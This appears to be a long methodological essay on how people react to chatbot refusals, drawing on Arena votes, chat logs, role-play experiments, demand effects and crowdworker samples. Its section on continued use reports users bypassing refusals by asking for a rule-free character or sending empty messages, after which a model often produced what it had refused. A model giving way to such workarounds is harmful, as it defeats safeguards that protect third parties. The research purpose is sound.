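The votes confirm that people dislike refusals of requests they wrote themselves. They are weaker evidence that refusals frustrate people, because when only one model refuses, the user still gets an answer from the other and may prefer it without feeling blocked.

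Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because they seem moralising or patronising. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of 3,200 request-response pairs, found that most models do justify refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user.

But the two kinds of refusal respond to different requests. If one model says it can't look up today's gold price and the other states a price, the user may suspect that the second made it up. If one model declines to write a rude joke and the other writes it, the user can see that the joke was possible. Ethical refusals could therefore lose more votes even if nobody minded their tone.

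### Longer refusals and partial answers

Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length raised the win rate by 9 percentage points. The same increase in how closely a refusal stuck to the subject of the prompt raised it by 1.6 points. Pasch concludes that developers should avoid stock phrases and give reasons or alternatives.

That may be good advice, but the same increase in length raised the win rate by about 8 points for answers of every kind. Voters may simply prefer longer answers, and these figures cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of length.

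The votes also provide no test of the main finding of the role-play experiment by Zheng and colleagues, that partial compliance is the least disliked refusal. Partial compliance contains no statement of refusal, so the classifier would probably count most examples as ordinary answers. The nearest category is ethical disclaimers, which did far better than refusals against an ordinary answer. But unlike partial compliance, a response with a disclaimer states a concern openly and may then give the user everything they asked for. In one of Pasch's examples, the response discourages gambling and then provides the betting formulas.

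### Refusals of sensitive requests

To find out whether people accept refusals of harmful requests more readily, Pasch ran the refused prompts through an OpenAI tool that flags content such as hate, violence and instructions for crime. The tool flagged 30% of the prompts. Ethical refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43% on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on the others. Refusals won 15% of votes on prompts about illegal activity but 5% on violent or sexual ones.

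These rates do not account for whether the other model also refused, which is probably more common for flagged prompts. A refusal is much more likely to win against another refusal than against an answer, so this alone could produce the whole difference.

The published win and loss rates for refusals could arise even if people judged refusals the same way however harmful the request. Suppose a refusal wins 4% of votes against an answer and loses 64%, and each model wins 20% when both refuse. If the other model also refuses 20% of unflagged prompts and 45% of flagged ones, refusals would win 7% of votes and lose 55% on unflagged prompts, and win 11% and lose 44% on flagged ones. These results match the published rates almost exactly, but every input except the 4% is invented.

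AI judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than users do. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had two models vote on the same pairs of answers as users. GPT-4o preferred the ethical refusal in 31% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 27%, compared with 8% for users. The gap is partly due to the models declaring fewer ties. But after Pasch adjusted for answer length and what the competing model did, an ethical refusal still lowered the win rate by 32 points among users and 12 points with GPT-4o as judge.

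Like participants in a role-play study, the AI judges had not asked the questions and did not need the answers. That can't fully explain why they were more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, because it applies equally to technical refusals, which GPT-4o and users penalised by the same 20 points. Pasch thinks the models favour ethical refusals because their developers trained them to value safety.

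### Whether refused users carry on

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examined whether refusals drive users away, which votes do not show. The study used conversations with 15 models between 2023 and 2025, drawn from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a public demonstration site, and WildChat, a free service whose users agreed to share their chats.

Chatbots generate their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil it in another. The method relies on this variation. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo began with an identical request for an episode of a series based on *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Comparing users who were refused with users who were not, after near-identical prompts, comes close to a randomised experiment on people whose intentions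 are real rather than role-played.

Repeated prompts are too rare to rely on alone, so Kireyev also adjusted statistically for each prompt's content and its score from OpenAI's moderation tool. The adjustment made a large difference for some models. Users whom Koala-13b refused were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message than those it answered, but only 3 points less likely after adjustment. Most of the original gap arose because people who send risky prompts often leave early whatever the chatbot does.

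In seven of Kireyev's 13 reasonably precise estimates, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. With one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lowered that chance by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, which fits the preference for longer refusals in Chatbot Arena.

Users who end a conversation after a refusal may keep using the chatbot. If they open a new conversation and get an answer there, they still count as having left the first one. In the three largest samples, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs of prompts came from the same internet address, so one person had often sent nearly the same request twice.

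Only about 14% of the refused conversations in these 13 samples continued after the refusal. Of the non-empty messages users sent right after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request. Another 20% tried to get round the safeguards, for instance by asking the chatbot to play a character without rules, compared with 6.5% of messages after an ordinary answer. With GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message makes the model respond again, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just refused.

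These users carried on because they were dissatisfied. Zheng and colleagues asked role players how willing they would be to use the chatbot again, and treated willingness as a favourable reaction. But someone who intends to keep trying until the chatbot complies might truthfully say they are very willing. The role players could not type a second request, so the experiment could not detect such persistence.

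### Role-play and real use compared

| Question | Role-play experiment | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Do people dislike refusals? | Yes. A bare refusal lowers satisfaction by 3.45 points on a 7-point scale | Yes. An ethical refusal wins 4% of votes against an ordinary answer |
| Does wording matter? | Yes. Partial compliance does best and a bare refusal worst | Yes. Longer refusals win more votes and end fewer conversations |
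| Do people resent refusals of harmful requests more? | The researchers concluded that they do, but the average ratings suggest slightly less resentment | Apparently less. Refusals win 11% of votes on flagged prompts and 7% on others |
| Do people stop using the chatbot? | A bare refusal lowers willingness to use it again by 2.98 points on a 7-point scale | The chance of another message falls by up to 17 percentage points, or not detectably |

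The role-play results and the records agree in the first two rows, which makes it more credible that role-play can detect large differences between responses. They agree only loosely on wording, because the role-play experiment compared kinds of refusal and the records mainly compare refusals by length.

In the third row, Zheng and colleagues' average ratings point in the same direction as Pasch's finding that refusals of flagged prompts lose fewer votes. The two studies seem to contradict each other only because Zheng and colleagues concluded that people with malicious motives react more negatively to refusals.

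The role-play experiment changed the motive and kept the request the same, whereas in Chatbot Arena the requests vary and the users' motives are unknown. People could mind refusals less when a request is obviously dangerous, yet mind them more when they have a harmful plan that depends on the answer.

Some Arena users also have no plan to use the answers they request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes LMSYS conversations as mainly attempts to evaluate models, and WildChat conversations as closer to everyday needs. Someone who asks for bomb-making instructions to see which model refuses is in effect role-playing an intention, and may vote for the refusal because it passed the test. The real-use column therefore probably contains some role-play.

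When one model refuses a harmful request and the other answers it in full, a user can also vote for the refusal and still keep the information. A fraudster with only one chatbot would not get the information if it refused.

Kireyev found that refusals by GPT-4o reduced continued use by 7.6 points in a sample of general WildChat traffic but by only 2.9 points in a sample selected for risky prompts. This is weak evidence that refusals matter less for riskier requests. Both estimates include only prompts with at least some sign of risk, and the typical risk score was slightly lower in the sample selected for risk (0.14, compared with 0.18). The gap between the estimates is also small enough to be due to chance.

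### Inferring intentions from text

Any study of records has to infer what users wanted from what they typed. This is impossible for the queries in the role-play experiment, because someone with either motive could have typed each one.

Even among requests with alarming text, most may come from people without harmful aims, because harmful aims are rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from someone with a harmful aim, and that a moderation tool flags 60% of those requests and 1% of all others. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 60 from people with harmful aims and 999 from everyone else, so only about 6% of flagged requests come from the people the researcher wants to study. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever harmful aims are much rarer than false alarms.

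This dilutes the effect of motive just as weak role adoption does in an experiment. If people with harmful aims resented refusals more than others who make flagged requests, by an amount *d*, average resentment across flagged requests would rise by only 0.06*d*. In a role-play study where 30% of participants adopted the role and the rest ignored the assigned motive, the average would rise by 0.3*d*, five times as much. Real records therefore aren't necessarily better evidence about malicious users, even though every intention in them is real.

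What users say about themselves does not prove what they intend. Someone who wants malware can claim to teach computer security, and a novelist may write in the voice of a murderer. Repeated attempts are better evidence that a person wants an answer, but they show only how much the person wants it, not why. For example, a user might try ten times to get the *Encanto* episode without meaning any harm.

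### Feedback in ordinary conversations

People also react to chatbots without voting, for example by writing "great job" or pointing out a mistake. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find such feedback in LMSYS and WildChat conversations. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read some of them, they found that users tended to praise a chatbot for not refusing an improper request. The role players also liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious.

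Refusals made up about 2.5% of LMSYS responses and less than 1% of WildChat responses, whether the feedback was positive, negative or absent. In samples of 1,000 responses, that is about 25 refusals for LMSYS and fewer than 10 for WildChat, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also leaves out users who quit after a refusal, since they give no written feedback. Still, because refusals are rare, the result suggests that most complaints about chatbots concern bad answers.

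Ratings from real users can also favour responses that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They used an automated classifier to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

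The ratings changed when there were signs that harm had already occurred. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their own values, or adopted judgments that weren't really theirs, received fewer thumbs up than average, and the users often expressed regret. But where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average, perhaps because the users did not know the beliefs were false.

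Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and people who choose to leave a rating may not be typical. A user's rating also isn't a good guide to what benefits them just because their intention is real. Role players and real users may both prefer the reply that gives them what they asked for, so agreement between them would not show that giving it was wise.

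### People and requests missing from the records

Some people never make a request because they expect the chatbot to refuse. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modelled this decision together with the choice between chatbots, using votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Their *discrete choice model* estimates how much people value each option from the choices they make. These choices include whether to send a safe or a risky prompt and which chatbot's response to prefer, given that either chatbot might refuse.

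They found that proprietary models give better answers than open-source ones but refuse more often. Weaker open-source models can therefore compete for users with risky prompts, and a rule that made all models equally strict could strengthen the competitive position of proprietary ones. If people choose prompts and models this way, the users a strict chatbot refuses are partly those who did not expect a refusal or had not found an alternative. Their reactions may differ from those of people who had already gone elsewhere.

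Records from one service also end when the user leaves it, so they don't show whether the person found the information through a search engine, used a different chatbot or dropped the plan. Surveys like the one for *Beyond the Single Turn* can collect these details from people who were seeking support, but are of little use for studying people who wanted help with a crime.

The random variation in chatbots' answers also reveals little about the most harmful requests. When a model refuses a request every time, there are no answered copies to compare with the refused ones. Kireyev could not estimate the effect precisely for Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky prompts, because its refusals were too predictable. Models probably refuse most consistently when a request's wording gives the clearest evidence of a harmful aim, so this method provides the least evidence about the users whose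 intentions are easiest to recognise.

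## Experiments that measure demand effects

Chat records are least informative about users with clearly harmful aims, so researchers still need other people to play those users. Unlike ordinary chatbot users, role players know that a researcher will read their answers, so demand effects can distort what they report. Researchers can measure this error more directly than most other errors by telling some participants what result the study is expected to find and comparing their answers with those of participants who weren't told.

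### Why participants help

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how demand effects arise. Participants guess the hypothesis from cues such as rumours about the study, the researcher's manner and the procedure itself. Most want the study to succeed and want to be good participants, so they adjust their behaviour to fit the hypothesis, often without realising it.

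Orne used informal trials to illustrate how cooperative people are when they take part in experiments. When he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically asked "Why?", whereas people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" In another trial, participants added up rows of random numbers, tore each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and started on the next. They kept going for hours, and said afterwards that they had thought the task was something like an endurance test. Each group had only three or four people, too few to measure how cooperative participants are.

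Orne suspected that cues influence participants most when they reveal a study's purpose without being obvious. A participant who fully understands what the researcher expects may "lean over backwards to be honest", which shifts the answers against the hypothesis. He also warned that asking participants what they guessed is unreliable, because they know a correct guess could disqualify their data, and the researcher would rather not lose it.

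### A role that suggests the result

In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues randomly assigned young men to play guards or prisoners in a mock prison. Some guards treated the prisoners cruelly, and the researchers attributed this to the situation. According to Haslam and Reicher (2019), people have presented the study to courts and officials to help explain events such as prison riots and the abuse of detainees during the Iraq War.

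Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* describes the guards' orientation the day before, at which the research team conveyed that they expected hostility towards the prisoners. It also quotes a recording about learning what happens in a "total institution" (one that controls its inmates' whole lives) and taking the findings to the media. A guard who supported that goal had a reason to be harsh beyond the role he was given.

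Bartels, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment*, tested the guard orientation in two studies. Participants playing guards gave more hostile and oppressive responses after an orientation with the suggestive language than after one with only basic information. The difference measures the effect of the suggestive language, but not how much of the cruelty in 1971 came from the orientation or how much hostility people show simply because they think guards are supposed to be hostile.

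A malicious role in a refusal study also suggests to participants how they should behave. A cooperative participant who plays a hacker and then rates their frustration could easily conclude that playing the role well means reporting frustration.

### Small effects in online surveys

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. The 11 tasks included sharing money with a stranger, making a risky investment and pressing two keys repeatedly for ten minutes. Some participants read a mild cue, that the researchers expected people with these instructions to do more (or less) than they normally would. Others read a strong one: "You will do us a favor if you" do more (or less).

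The mild cues for "more" and "less" moved average answers 0.13 standard deviations apart, and the strong cues moved them 0.6 standard deviations apart. If frustration ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, these gaps would be about a quarter of a point and 1.2 points. When people repeated a task with a strong cue added, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% moved the other way. Hypothetical choices shifted about as much as paid ones, so the lack of payment in most refusal studies may not make demand effects worse, although it causes other errors.

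In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news articles from different outlets. Some read that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, while others read the opposite prediction. Neither prediction shifted the results in its direction. In later experiments, the researchers offered a 25-cent bonus for answering as predicted. The bonus sometimes made a difference but had no detectable effect on average.

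Few participants had worked out the hypothesis. With no extra information, 33% picked it from a list of six or seven. If everyone who didn't know it chose at random, only about 20% knew it. Explicit statements of the hypothesis raised the share of correct answers by 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses the possibility that demand effects are small online because many people barely read the questions. In that case, small demand effects would be a poor reason to trust their answers.

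*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) is more relevant to refusals, because one of its experiments used a vignette about a moral dilemma. Telling participants the hypothesis changed what they believed about the study but not how they answered. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that demand effects probably have a limited impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

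These findings are reassuring about people who answer as themselves, since they usually have an opinion to report when asked, for example, whether extremists should be allowed to hold a rally. A crowdworker asked how a hacker feels about a refusal has no such feeling to consult and may rely more on cues about what the researchers expect, but none of these experiments tested this possibility.

Demand effects also vary widely between studies. In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 effects from 52 studies that manipulated what participants knew about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, but the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89. If effects follow a bell curve with the spread they report, about a quarter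 are negative, meaning the cues push answers away from the hypothesis. A researcher therefore cannot correct for demand by subtracting 0.21 from every result.

### Large effects face to face

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, interviewed 450 men in Bangalore. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same video clip on two identical phones and said that one of them used her new video player. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the clip on the phone she said had her player, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. When a foreign interviewer with a translator asked auto-rickshaw drivers, 35 preferred the clip she said was on her player and 7 preferred the other.

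The researchers then made one clip visibly worse. The table shows how many of the 50 men in each group preferred it.

| Participants | Whose player showed the worse clip | Preferred the worse clip | Preferred the better clip | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody's in particular | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | The local interviewer's | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | The foreign interviewer's | 27 | 19 | 4 |
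| Students | Nobody's in particular | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | The foreign interviewer's | 10 | 38 | 2 |

Politeness may not explain all of this. The interviewer called her player "new", so some men may have expected a better picture and believed they saw one. Either way, they probably would not have reported that preference without her remark.

These effects are much larger than those in the online surveys, and several differences between the studies could explain why. The interviewer in Bangalore told the drivers which player was hers, so they had nothing to guess. In many surveys, participants see only one version of the material and have to imagine the others before they can work out what the researcher is comparing. The drivers also gave their verdict face to face to someone of higher social status, while survey participants answer privately on a web page. When the two clips were identical,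 the drivers had no reason to prefer either, so even a slight wish to please could decide their answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because many drivers also chose the clip that was clearly worse.

Demand effects can occur even without an interviewer. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024), Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson use two experiments, one of them on typing, to argue that researchers should control for these effects even when a computer runs the study and measures performance.

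Zheng and colleagues collected ratings of refusals online with no interviewer present, which should keep demand effects small. But participants saw several kinds of reply under both kinds of motive, which made it easier to guess what the study was comparing. A developer who demonstrates a new refusal style to users in person is likely to see a bias more like the one in Bangalore.

### Putting limits on the error

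Researchers rarely know which cues participants noticed, so they cannot simply subtract the demand effect. de Quidt and colleagues instead add cues of their own, strong enough to outweigh any already in the study, and use the answers as limits. The method has four steps:

1. Run the study as usual.
2. Give the same study to two more randomly chosen groups, asking one for higher answers and the other for lower answers.
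3. Take the averages of these two groups, *a*⁺ and *a*⁻, as the upper and lower limits on what participants would answer if they had no wish to please.
4. To put limits on a difference between two conditions, combine the averages in the least and most favourable ways. The lower limit is *a*⁻ in the first condition minus *a*⁺ in the second, and the upper limit is *a*⁺ in the first minus *a*⁻ in the second.

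In the key-pressing task, paying people for their score raised their effort. This effect was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations when bounded using mild cues, and between 0.23 and 1.21 when bounded using strong cues. Even the wider range excludes zero, so participants' wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Suppose a researcher uses the method to test whether people playing an identity thief find a bare refusal more frustrating than partial compliance. All the numbers in this table are invented.

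| Request to participants | Bare refusal | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Mild, for lower ratings | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Mild, for higher ratings | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Strong, for lower ratings | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Strong, for higher ratings | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The ordinary study finds a difference of 1.0 point. With the mild requests, the limits are 4.8 − 4.2 = 0.6 and 5.1 − 3.9 = 1.2, so bare refusals are still more frustrating. With the strong requests, the limits are 4.2 − 4.7 = −0.5 and 5.6 − 3.5 = 2.1. This range includes zero, so the whole difference could be a demand effect if the study's own cues were as strong as asking for a favour. If the cues were no stronger than a statement of what the researcher expects, the difference is real, at least for people playing the role. Chance variation between the groups would widen both ranges.

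The limits are valid only if participants, on the whole, want to comply rather than defy the researcher, and if the added request outweighs the cues already present. de Quidt and colleagues express the second condition with a simple model. Let *p* be how much a participant trusts the study's own cues, and *r* how much they trust the added request, both between 0 and 1. If the two conflict, the participant's belief about what the researcher wants is

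(*p* − *r*) / (1 − *pr*),

where 1 means certainty that the researcher wants what the study's own cues suggest, and −1 means certainty that the researcher wants the opposite. Suppose a malicious role hints at high frustration with *p* = 0.5, and a mild request for low ratings has *r* = 0.3. The result is 0.2 / 0.85 ≈ 0.24, so the participant still thinks the researcher wants high ratings. Even the group asked for low ratings then exaggerates, and its average is no longer a lower limit.

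Role-play further complicates the method, which assumes that the request changes only what participants think the researcher wants. If a participant playing a hacker reads "we expect people to be more frustrated than they normally would be", they may take this as information about the character. If their answer changed, the researcher could not tell whether they understood the role differently or wanted to please.

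Refusal studies could still adopt the method at little extra cost. De Quidt and colleagues found that repeating a task at the end of a study, with a request added, gave limits similar to those from separate groups.

### How much demand could explain

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could use strong requests to reverse a result. The participants were 236 students and nearly 1,500 people from Mechanical Turk and Prolific. To try to hide each known difference between two conditions, the researchers compared people asked to give low answers in the normally higher-scoring condition with people asked to give high answers in the other. The known differences remained every time. But where there was normally no difference, opposite requests could create a statistically significant one in the large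 online samples.

Demand effects therefore seem much less likely to explain large differences than small ones. A rough calculation suggests this also holds for the results from Zheng and colleagues. Suppose their frustration ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, their participants respond to cues as much as the average participant in de Quidt and colleagues' study, and the ordinary average lies midway between the two limits. Cues as strong as the mild requests could then shift each average by up to 0.13 points.

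The difference between a bare refusal and partial compliance involves two averages, so it could be wrong by 0.26 points. An error of that size would hardly matter, because the difference was 1.97 points in the benign role and 1.52 in the malicious role. But the 0.45-point gap between the two roles involves four averages, so it could be wrong by 0.52 points. Mild cues could therefore account for all the evidence that motive changes how much better partial compliance does than a bare refusal.

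Cues as powerful as the strong requests could shift each average by 0.6 points, which would leave a difference of at least 0.77 points in the benign role and 0.32 in the malicious one. Only the largest response that de Quidt and colleagues found in any task, 1.06 standard deviations, would remove both differences. Their tasks did not include rating a refusal, so the calculation gives only a sense of scale.

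### Cues that come with a malicious role

Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues saw a benign and a malicious motive with each chatbot, one after the other. Orne noted that when researchers give the same test twice with something in between, even the dullest student knows that they expect a change. Asking the same questions after each motive gives participants a similar clue and pushes them to exaggerate whatever effect they think a motive should have, in either direction.

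Each participant's chatbots refused either only the malicious requests or only the benign ones, which may have suggested which ratings the researchers expected. Someone who guessed that the study was about whether chatbots refuse the right people would rate refusals more favourably, and full answers less favourably, in the malicious role. The average ratings show this pattern, but sincere moral judgments would produce it too.

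Evidence on whether such comparisons distort results is mixed. De Quidt and colleagues quote economists who expect demand effects to be stronger when each person sees several conditions. A 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston largely dismissed this worry and recommended repeated measure designs whenever possible. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced respondents.

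Some participants assigned a malicious role may also act like a stereotypical villain. They know from films that thwarted criminals get angry, and they may think the researcher wants a convincing performance. Their acting raises the frustration that refusals seem to cause in the malicious role, so motive appears to matter more than it does. It probably also exaggerates the advantage of partial compliance, because a reply that does not openly refuse gives the character less to be angry about. A researcher could easily mistake this acting for successful role adoption.

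Other participants may want to show that they disapprove of the role. This is *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. Mummolo and Peterson distinguish it from demand effects because the answer that looks good may not be the one the researcher hopes for. To avoid seeming to side with an identity thief, a participant playing one might rate a refusal as less frustrating, and a full answer as worse, than a real thief would. Frustration ratings should fall most for a bare refusal, which most clearly turns the thief away, so this bias shrinks the measured advantage of partial compliance.

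Participants assigned a malicious role may overstate their frustration to play the villain or understate it to show disapproval, and these distortions can cancel each other out. Suppose a quarter of participants overstate their frustration by 2 points, a quarter understate it by 2 points and the rest answer accurately. The average is correct, and motive may appear to have no effect even though half the participants are distorting their answers. But the ratings would be more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2 points rising to about 2.4. Researchers who assign malicious roles should therefore compare the spread of ratings between roles as well as the averages, although a wider spread could also mean that some people adopted the role and others didn't.

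The bounding method does not reliably correct for social desirability. A request for higher ratings changes what participants think the researcher wants, but someone embarrassed to sympathise with a criminal may still hide that sympathy. Others may take the request as permission to admit their frustration. The shift in ratings then reflects both a wish to please the researcher and relief from embarrassment, and the researcher can't separate the two.

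The cue from seeing both motives is easier to test. A researcher could show some participants both motives and others only one, with the same requests and replies. If motive had a larger effect among people who saw both, the comparison probably contributed to it. People who saw only the malicious motive could still act like a villain or distance themselves from the role, but they would have no benign version of the same task to compare it with.

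## Who takes part: crowdworkers, and AI systems answering for them

Crowdworkers have an extra reason to give researchers what they seem to want, because researchers can reject a submission and a worker with too many rejections no longer qualifies for many studies. This system favours people who follow instructions, who may be unlike the malicious users they are asked to play.

### How a platform fills a study

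Crowdworkers first register with a platform. CloudResearch, which supplies survey participants, asks everyone who joins its Connect platform for government identification and a matching selfie. A researcher then sets conditions for a study, and workers who meet them can choose it, probably by subject, length and pay. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication: How Well Do My Results Generalize Now?*, filled a Prolific survey of 800 people in two and a half hours, so their sample consisted of people who were looking for work at the time.

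For their refusal experiment, Zheng and colleagues accepted Prolific workers in the United States with at least 100 submissions and an approval rate of at least 99%. This approval threshold is stricter than the 95% that *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) describes as standard practice.

A strict filter on past rejections can remove most of the workers who bend rules. Suppose 10% of workers often ignore instructions and have 3% of their submissions rejected, while the rest have 0.5% rejected. If the filter admits only workers with at most one rejection in 100 submissions, about 19% of the rule-benders and 91% of the others will pass. This cuts the rule-benders' share of the sample from 10% to about 2%. The starting figures are invented, and ignoring a survey's instructions is very different from hacking a company. But if the same people tend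 to do both, the filter leaves fewer participants who resemble a malicious user.

The real effect may be smaller. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (2026) points out that academics are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, so careless workers can keep a good record. A fraudster who fills in surveys carefully would also keep a good record, though few successful fraudsters would spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire for $3, at Prolific's rate of $12 an hour.

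Some crowdworkers really intend to deceive the researchers. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, offered video interviews to people whose answers looked automated. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), he found that they were real people, often abroad and with little English, filling in surveys for money. He also found Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale. Researchers exclude these people for good reason, but this removes some of the few participants known to be deceiving someone for gain.

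### Inattention and experience

Douglas and colleagues gave the same survey to about 2,600 people from five sources. They called a respondent high-quality if the person passed at least four of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, shared no account, IP address or location with another respondent, wrote no nonsense, and did not describe their own answers as poor. The students were exempt from the address and location checks. Midway through, everyone watched a 75-second video and later had to pick its description from three options.

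| Source | High-quality respondents | Identified the video | Surveys in the past week (median) | Surveys in the past year (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 68% | 83% | 13.5 | 170 |
| CloudResearch | 62% | 82% | 40 | 800 |
| Qualtrics | 53% | 75% | 5 | 50 |
| University students | 53% | 73% | 2 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk | 26% | 52% | 15 | 130 |

The CloudResearch sample also came from Mechanical Turk, but through the company's filters, so screening seems to make a large difference.

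The 68% figure for Prolific understates how attentive its workers were, since at least 98% passed each attention check. Most of the losses came from people who finished too fast (10%), said their own data were poor (14%) or shared a location (10%), which attentive people can do if they live in the same town. If these three failures were unrelated, they alone would cut the sample to about 70%.

The video is a more useful test, because participants in a role-play study also have to take in a short piece of material and use it. Assuming that everyone who had forgotten the video guessed at random, only about 75% of Prolific workers and 28% of unfiltered Mechanical Turk workers knew which one they had seen. Refusal studies rely less on memory, since participants rate each reply straight after reading the motive.

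In 2021, Peer and colleagues, some of whom were affiliated with Prolific, reported that Prolific had the best data. CloudResearch's researchers objected that the team had switched off many of CloudResearch's filters, and Peer and colleagues republished their findings with a second study that used the filters. Douglas and colleagues, who took no money from the platforms, later found in their own comparison that the gap between Prolific and CloudResearch was no longer significant once they adjusted for demographics.

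A filter that screens out inattentive participants can also select for experienced ones, which is a separate problem. Requiring 100 earlier submissions guarantees that everybody has taken part in many studies. These participants know what an attention check looks like and have probably seen other instructions that begin "you are". They may take on a role easily or treat it as one more form to complete, and passing an attention check doesn't show which they are doing.

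Researchers can look for less practised participants in market research panels. *Online panels in social science research* (2019) suggests that members of these panels are probably less familiar with behavioural studies. Members of the Qualtrics sample had taken fewer surveys than Prolific's workers, but they were less attentive and their average age was 64.

### How well online samples match the public

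An attentive newcomer may still differ from the people a researcher wants to study. In *How Well Do My Results Generalize?*, Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek (2019) compared answers about online security and privacy from 480 Mechanical Turk workers, a web panel of 428 people and a telephone survey of 3,000. The telephone survey used randomly selected phone numbers, so it could represent the whole country, but it cost about $80,000, compared with $500 for the Mechanical Turk sample.

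The web panel matched the census on age, race, gender and income, but the Mechanical Turk workers were closer to the public among people under 50 or with some college education. Neither online sample represented older people well.

Tang and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 with 800 people from Mechanical Turk and two Prolific samples of 800. Their benchmark was a Pew Research Center survey of 4,272 people. For each question, they calculated the *total variation distance*, the smallest share of one sample that would have to change its answers to match the other. On one factual question, 63% of Pew's respondents were right, 9% were wrong and 28% were unsure, compared with 87%, 3% and 11% on Prolific. The distance is half the sum of the three differences, or 0.24, so about a quarter of the sample would have to answer differently.

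| Type of question | Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk, screened and weighted | Prolific, matched to the census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Knowledge | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Experiences | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Perceptions | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Beliefs | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The earlier good result for Mechanical Turk no longer held. When asked to define digital privacy in their own words, 39% of its workers gave nonsensical, irrelevant or copied answers, compared with under 1% on Prolific. Evidence of a platform's reliability can evidently go out of date within five years.

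Prolific workers resembled the public in their opinions and experiences but knew more about security. They also used more social media, though Pew had collected its data in 2019 and habits may have changed since. Matching the Prolific sample to the census on age, sex and ethnicity raised the cost by about three quarters and reduced the average distance only from 0.14 to 0.13.

Ratings of a refusal are closer to opinions than to factual knowledge, so these results are fairly encouraging for studies of ordinary chatbot users. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) also found encouraging evidence when they repeated 27 survey experiments on online convenience samples. The results closely matched those from nationally representative samples, and the researchers think this is because the treatments affected different kinds of people in much the same way.

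That explanation offers no reassurance about malicious users, because we don't know whether they react differently. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) similarly distinguishes theories about people in general, which can be tested on many samples, from theories about a selected group, which require a sample and a setting that match that group.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns researchers not to "silently upgrade" crowdworkers into users. In their summary, Zheng and colleagues go further than treating crowdworkers as users and call the motives they assigned them "actual user motivation".

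### Why weighting cannot supply a missing intention

Researchers often correct an unrepresentative sample by *weighting*, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. If young people make up half the sample but 80% of the target population, each young person's answer counts for more. This works when young people in the sample answer like young people in the target population.

A researcher might want to know how much more frustrating fraudsters find a bare refusal than partial compliance. If nobody in the sample is a fraudster, every rating is a participant's guess at how a fraudster would feel.

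| Age | Share of sample | Share of fraudsters | Effect in sample | Effect among fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 80% | 1.8 points | 0.3 points |
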